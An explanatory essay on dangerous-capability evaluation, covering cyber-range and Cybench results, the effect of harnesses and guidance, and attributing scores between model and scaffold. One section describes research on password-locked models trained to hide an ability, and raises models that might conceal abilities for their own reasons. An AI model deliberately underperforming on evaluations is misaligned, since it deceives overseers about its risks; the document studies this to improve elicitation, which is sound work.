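AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports success rates of 6 in 10 on one range and 3 in 10 on the other, which no model had completed before. At 30% per attempt, an attacker with five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is relevant if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, but it overstates the danger if the first failure alerts the defenders.

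Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about 5% of the time, so a score of zero does not rule out a substantial risk.

Some evaluators now test the effect of encouragement separately. Anthropic describes runs of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in which every model had the same harness and up to 300 turns. In one version, the harness also prompted a model to continue if it stopped early and warned it when it was about to run out of turns. Each version had three trials. The added prompts contained no hints about the solution, so any gain would have come from correcting what METR calls a spurious failure. Running both versions is better than running only the one with encouragement, because comparing the results shows how much the model depends on encouragement.

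### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Evaluators normally can't tell how well their elicitation worked, because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

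The score with the password shows how much there is to recover. A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden gap that elicitation closes:

(score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 55% after elicitation, the evaluator has recovered 90% of the hidden ability. (Again, the figures are invented.)

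Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples to recover the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have revealed an ability the model already had.

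When the researchers locked a model's abilities in both coding and mathematics, examples from one also helped to unlock the other. This matters for safety testing because an evaluator may have good examples for only part of a dangerous subject.

Training on poor examples worked less well. When the examples were answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below those with the password, and adding more such examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens what can be concluded from that test. The problem will get worse if models surpass human experts, because nobody will then be able to write examples as good as the best answers the model can produce.

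An evaluator who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognise them. The researchers rewarded the locked model for correct answers, and this often recovered most of the ability. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward, as in mathematics when it was imitating a very weak model.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the hidden ability prompting can recover. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the lock against clever prompts, so they considered their models a poor test of that method. Their locks may also have been unusually easy to open. In two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked model. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. A model that hid an ability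 for reasons of its own might be harder still to unlock.

Greenblatt and colleagues consider a model to have an ability, even a hidden one, if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. An attacker can use a dictionary, so a safety test may need to include help that this definition rules out.

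### Cybench's guiding questions

Evaluators have measured such help in cybersecurity. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each requiring the solver to find a secret string called a flag. Human teams had taken between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per task. In the unguided version, a model received only the task. In the guided version, it had to answer a series of questions about intermediate steps before being asked for the flag.

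Here are the results for single attempts. The last column gives the average share of questions that each model answered correctly in the guided version:

| Model | Found the flag, unguided | Found the flag, guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
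| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Someone who already knew the solution wrote the questions, and they revealed a lot about it, so the guided version did part of the model's work. In one task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a flaw, but the next question named the file, and GPT-4o went on to find the flag.

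Even so, guidance made little difference overall. The eight models found 31 flags in 320 attempts without it and 35 in 320 with it, and three of them did slightly worse with it. An unguided model also had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided one had 5 for each question, including the last, which asked for the flag. Guidance could therefore give a model more steps in total but fewer for finding the flag. The evaluators would have had to match these step limits to isolate the effect of the questions.

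Guidance looked more useful when the model had three attempts and a different harness that let it interact with a terminal more freely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 20.0% of the flags without guidance and 27.5% with it. The hardest task it solved without guidance had taken a human team 11 minutes, and the hardest it solved with guidance had taken a human team just over 2 hours. But the human teams had no guiding questions, so the guided result doesn't mean that Claude matched two hours of human work.

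The last column of the table is based on questions that specify which steps to take, so a model that answers half of them correctly can't necessarily do half of an attack by itself. o1-preview answered nearly half correctly but found only a tenth of the flags. Partial credit is still useful for detecting progress before a model can finish a whole task, and a developer who saw only the 10% might have underestimated how close the model was.

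These models are now very old. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks it was given. Guidance can't raise that score, so researchers need harder tasks to learn anything from guided tests.

### The model alone, with tools or with an expert

A single test can't measure everything a safety decision depends on. Three common questions call for different amounts of help:

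| Question | Help that belongs in the test | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do by itself? | A working harness, but no hints or human steering | Counting steps that a person chose |
| What can it do with tools that users can get? | The best available harness, enough tokens and repeated attempts | Testing only the evaluator's usual harness |
| What can it help an expert to do? | Advice and corrections from specialists | Crediting the model with what the expert could do alone |

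OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra answers the second question. Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and the overview describes what it can do "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The rated capability therefore includes the use of tools but not step-by-step human guidance. An evaluator who withheld the tools could have rated Astra too low, and one who supplied Cybench-style questions would have tested a different capability.

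The third question also requires a comparison with people who don't have the model. Suppose specialists complete 60% of a set of tasks alone and 65% with a model's help, while beginners complete 5% alone and 40% with help. The model adds 5 points to the specialists' score and 35 to the beginners', so most of the added danger would come from the beginners, even though the specialists' 65% is the more alarming score.

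## Methods for separating the system's share from the evaluator's

An evaluator needs some idea of what it means for a model to be able to do something before deciding how much help to include in a test. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed definitions, and evaluators have practical methods for judging whether a score came from the model or from the help it had. Each method can attribute the score wrongly, so it is useful to know when that happens.

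### What it takes to have a capability

It is too generous to say that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and harness, because the prompt may supply the answer. If a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right every time without adding the numbers.

The conditional analysis of model abilities, a proposal from philosophy, also requires that under some set of conditions the model succeed reliably whenever it is trying to do the task. A model is "trying" to add if adding explains its answers better than anything else it might be doing, whether or not it has any intention to add.

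An evaluator can check by editing the question, since the answer should change if and only if the edit matters to the task. If the evaluator changes "23 + 34" to "24 + 34", a model that adds will answer 58, while one that obeys the instruction will still answer 57. If the evaluator instead rewords "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34", a model that adds will still answer 57.

The evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers where the model wasn't trying, and takes the success rate under the best conditions. Refusals therefore don't lower the model's measured ability. METR similarly treats them as spurious failures. But discarding answers can overstate a model's ability. If a model tries on 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right, its success rate is 90%, although it answered only 9% of all the questions correctly. The proposal advises caution when a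 model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

This account works well when the prompt contains the answer, but less well when it contains the method. Suppose the prompt for the chessboard puzzle says to compare the numbers of black and white squares, and the evaluator then removes different pairs of squares. A covering always exists when the two squares have opposite colours, so a model that counts colours will be right about every pair. Its answer changes when it should and stays the same when the prompt is reworded. By this account, the model is therefore trying and succeeds every time, so it counts as able to tell whether the board can be covered, even if it would never have thought of the colours itself.

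That verdict is correct if the ability being measured is applying the colouring method, but wrong if it is finding a method, because the test gives no evidence that the model can do that. An evaluator who wants to measure whether the model can find a method has to define the task that way and include puzzles where colouring doesn't help. If the model keeps counting colours on those puzzles, the hint explains its behaviour better than a search for a method does. The analysis can therefore expose a hint only after the evaluator has decided whether finding the hinted idea is part of the task.

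*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines assistance as a change in the input that reduces the work a task needs, or improves performance within a fixed amount of work, while everything stored in the system stays the same. By this definition, the colouring hint is assistance, but Fable 5's memory of the plot of FireRed is not, because that memory is stored in the system. A sharper picture of the chessboard is also assistance, so an evaluator can use the definition to identify what came from outside the system, but not to decide which outside help is fair.

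### Failures with other causes

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is what it knows. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, so they have some expectation that things fall. Their poor hand control hides this expectation when they drop their toys as if nothing would happen.

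Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one with sign language. It learned some signs but never the grammar. Firestone sees a parallel in nine image-recognition networks from the late 2010s. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Both the networks and people chose between the same two labels, so the answer format was not the obstacle.

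Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring side requirements that can make a capable model fail. They also warn against dismissing a model's strategy because people wouldn't use it. A strange rule that kept working on new grids would therefore deserve full credit, but many of the odd rules that Beger and colleagues found in ARC puzzles failed that test.

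Side requirements seem to cost small models more than large ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They used a more and a less demanding version of four tasks. The last column gives the strength of the evidence that the gap between the versions shrinks as models grow (smaller p-values are stronger evidence):

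| Task | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb's Digit Matrices | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities the model gives to listed answers | p = 0.009 |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Not significant |
| Last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly | p = 0.005 |
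| Grammar | State which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | p = 0.046 |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, on the digit puzzles and on predicting words. On both tasks, the ability showed up earlier with the less demanding version. An evaluator who used only the demanding version would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

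Guessing could explain part of the pattern, though. A model that can't solve the coat problem will almost never write the right price, but it will pick the right one of two prices half the time. The gap between the versions would then shrink as models improved, even if the demanding version didn't understate their ability. This affects the top two rows of the table. Guessing is less of a concern for the grammar task, where both versions offer two choices, and for the word prediction task, which doesn't involve choosing. The grammar result is only just significant, so word prediction is the best evidence.

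Andrew Lampinen found another kind of mismatch in how models and people had been compared. Earlier research had reported that language models were worse than people at sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, they consistently did better than the people had, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have initially done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

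Withholding examples and instructions from the model was unfair here because the people it was compared with had something similar. In most of the cases so far, the worry was that examples and instructions helped the model too much.

### Removing a component or replacing the model

The most common practical test is ablation, which measures what a component adds when everything else is in place. The losses from separate ablations can't always be summed, because they may overlap. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 lost 17.2 points without PRO-LONG's log, and 18.1 points when it had the log but could only read it. Subtracting both losses from its full score of 41.2% would leave about 6 points for the model, but that isn't a sensible estimate because both losses include most of the same joint gain.

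An evaluator who removes components one at a time can underestimate those that duplicate each other. If a harness supplies both a map and written directions, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the evaluator could conclude that neither helped. The evaluator would catch this error by removing both.

Another test keeps the harness and replaces the model with a weaker one or a simple script. If the score barely changes, the original model can't have contributed much. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used a script this way in an experiment on how models cope with stress. The models had to collect records page by page from an unreliable data service, using a limited number of requests. In one condition, the limit dropped partway through.

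Lowering the request limit reduced the share of records collected by 8.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 4.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fixed script that always retried failed requests lost 9.6 points. Most of the loss came from the limit itself rather than from how well each model handled pressure, because the lower limit allowed exactly as many requests as there were pages. Each failed request therefore left one page uncollected, whether the model retried it or moved on.

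The replacement can also mislead. A small model that can't format a request properly may score zero even in a harness that handles nearly all of the task. A script avoids this problem, but its author knows the task and may have done the hard reasoning while writing it. Random choices contain no such knowledge, but they are very easy to beat. In a long game, random play will score close to zero in almost any harness, so beating it is weak evidence of the model's share.

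### New tasks and human comparisons

If a harness raises scores on tasks its designer had not seen, it must provide more than answers to particular tasks. When Lehmann and Vahdati had models revise their own harnesses, about two thirds of the average improvement did not transfer to other games. Results on a single new task are weak evidence, since the Duke harness succeeded on one ARC-AGI-3 variant but failed on another game.

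Unseen tasks also lose their value with use. Suppose a designer tries 20 worthless changes and measures each one on the same set of new tasks, with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to add between 5 and 6 points on average, by luck alone. A designer who keeps that change has fitted the harness to the new tasks without reading any of them. The final measurement therefore needs another set of tasks that nobody has used before.

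A task can also be new to the designer but familiar to the model, as the plot of FireRed was to Fable 5. Or it can be harder in some irrelevant way, as the shuffled alphabets were for a model that couldn't count letters, so a falling score can have more than one cause.

Giving people the same materials as the system helps to show how much of the task those materials leave undone. Qin and Simon did this with Kepler's numbers, and their experiment also corrected an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems by an inflated picture of human ability.

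Firestone describes a case where limiting people's choices made their answers more like a machine's. Some image-recognition networks confidently labelled patterns of stripes and swirls as a "crossword puzzle". People would never call them that, but a person can say "stripes", while the network had to choose from a fixed list of objects. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. Agreement above chance is a low standard, but it suggests that the list of labels caused some of the strangeness in the network's answers.

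The limits of human perception can also contribute to a measured difference between people and a system. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network label it a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled the networks. The altered cats had visible dog-like features, and people who saw them briefly also tended to answer "dog". So some of the original difference came from the eye rather than from how people interpret what they see.

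However, identical materials don't always make a comparison fair. Someone who had to play ARC-AGI-3 from a page of 4,096 characters would probably do badly, and the result would be poor evidence about their reasoning. Firestone's example is an experiment on recognising objects from small patches of a photograph, in which the researchers had picked patches that suited people. People's accuracy collapsed once the patches shrank past a certain size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually, which looked like a basic difference in how people and networks see. On patches that suited the networks, their accuracy collapsed just as suddenly as people's had.

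### Letting the representation change

An evaluator can let the system build its own representation of the problem, as Astra did with its shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Success is then good evidence that the evaluator didn't do that part of the work, though the system may have learned the approach in training. To find out how much a model's notes contain, an evaluator could give them to a weaker model. If the weaker model starts playing well, the notes contain much of what the stronger one worked out. If it doesn't, the notes may omit something important, or the weaker model may be unable to use them.

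Evaluators can also test several representations and report the spread. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in each of the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers. One model's score varied by 0.267 out of 1 across the harnesses, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another.

With only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, though, chance could explain much of this spread. If a model succeeded half the time in every harness, and all its attempts were independent, the gap between its best and worst scores across the four harnesses would average about 0.27. The real noise is probably smaller, because every harness used the same tasks. The researchers treat the figures as rough estimates. To interpret a spread between harnesses, an evaluator also needs to know how much scores vary when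 the same test is repeated unchanged.

The range also tends to widen as the evaluator adds representations, so a range over 50 prompts isn't comparable with one over five. An average gives equal weight to common layouts and ones that no user would choose.

### Moving decisions from the harness to the model

An evaluator can also transfer decisions to the model in stages. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues did this with ComtradeBench, their own earlier benchmark and the source of the request-limit experiment. The model must fetch every page of a set of trade records, handle failed requests, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the clean records. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

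The harness was doing the difficult part. The researchers defined three levels of help:

| Level | Work done by the harness | Decisions left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetching pages, removing duplicates and totals, submitting | Which query to run and when to stop fetching |
| L1 | Fetching pages and writing the final file | Whether to retry or skip a failed request |
| L2 | Only passing on the model's requests | Everything else, including writing out the clean records |

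The original scorer was also flawed because it never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave 0.987 out of 1 both to correct records and to a set of invented records with a consistent report. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and the original scorer did not meet that standard.

The researchers therefore added a scorer that checks the records themselves. It uses F₁, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the model submitted. Seven models then did one task at L0 and L2, five times each. At L0 they all submitted identical data, so they tied at 0.987 with the original scorer and at 1.000 with the new one. At L2 they came apart:

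| Model at L2 | Original scorer | Correctness of records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the scorer would have left every model tied. Changing only the harness would have put Llama's score within 0.25 of GPT-5's, even though Llama submitted no correct records and GPT-5 submitted all of them.

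Across five tasks with ten runs each, the L2 averages ranged from 0.974 for Fable 5 to zero for Llama and a small Qwen model. GPT-5 and Haiku had similar averages (0.930 and 0.924) but very different worst runs (zero and 0.787).

These differences come from the models' behaviour, but not always from the ability the task was meant to test. The task in the table was meant to test removing duplicates. GPT-4o began every run by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request with an error that carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In a follow-up with 30 runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 in 14 of them and succeeded each time. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up and submitted nothing. Whenever it obtained any records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. Its low score therefore reflects how it recovers from a misleading error message,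 and is weak evidence of how well it removes duplicates.

Llama's zeros are similar. It collected about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so writing out the clean records was at least part of the obstacle.

A larger task shows how L2 can fail as a test. Its 750 records took about 54 tokens each to write, or 40,500 in total, but the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000 tokens, depending on the type of model. Even a perfect model could submit at most about 111 or 222 records, which caps the score at roughly 0.26 or 0.46. The researchers excluded this task from the main results because it measured the output limit rather than the models' decisions.

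L1 should have avoided this by leaving the model a single relevant decision. But retrying had no penalty, so models had no reason to skip a failed request, and none did in 120 runs. A decision with only one sensible option can't separate good models from bad ones. A score can support a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about and different choices lead to different scores.

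### Dividing the credit

Even with a full set of scores, someone has to choose how to share the credit. In the invented example with models A and B, changing both the model and the representation raised the score from 20 to 75. The model's part of that gain was 40 points if it changed first and 5 if it changed second. A common solution is to average over the possible orders:

- Model: (40 + 5) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points
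- Representation: (15 + 50) ÷ 2 = 32.5 points

The two shares add up to the full 55 points. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

From a starting score of 20, the better model alone adds 40 points and the richer representation alone adds 50. If the gains were additive, the final score would be 110 out of 100. It is actually 75, so the gains overlap by 35 points. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made subtracts half of the overlap, 17.5 points, from each gain. This equal split comes from the averaging method, since the scores determine only the size of the overlap.

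The result also depends on how the evaluator counts the changes. Suppose the rich representation consists of a clear notation and a hint, and neither raises any score without the other. There are now three changes and six possible orders. The model adds 5 points in the two orders where it comes last and 40 in the other four. Its average share is (2 × 5 + 4 × 40) ÷ 6, or about 28.3 points, up from 22.5, although all the original scores are the same. Someone who wanted to make the model look better could raise its share further by dividing the representation into more such parts.

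The same calculation works on real scores. In the PokéAgent Challenge's battles, Gemma 3 1B scored 13% on the PokéAgent harness and Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% on PokéChamp. Switching from Gemma to Llama first attributes 20 points to the model and 8 to the harness. Switching harnesses first attributes 29 points to the harness and −1 to the model. Averaging the two orders gives 9.5 points for the model and 18.5 for the harness, but these averages obscure that Llama had no advantage over Gemma on PokéChamp.

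The number of runs grows quickly as more components are compared. Two versions of each of ten components make 1,024 combinations, and evaluators must run each combination enough times to get a reliable score. They can sample some of the orders in which components are swapped instead of testing them all, but that adds more uncertainty to the shares.

For most decisions, the separate scores are more useful than the shares. A company that already uses the rich representation would gain 5 points by moving from model A to model B, and one with the plain representation would gain 40, so the average of 22.5 points describes neither company's gain.
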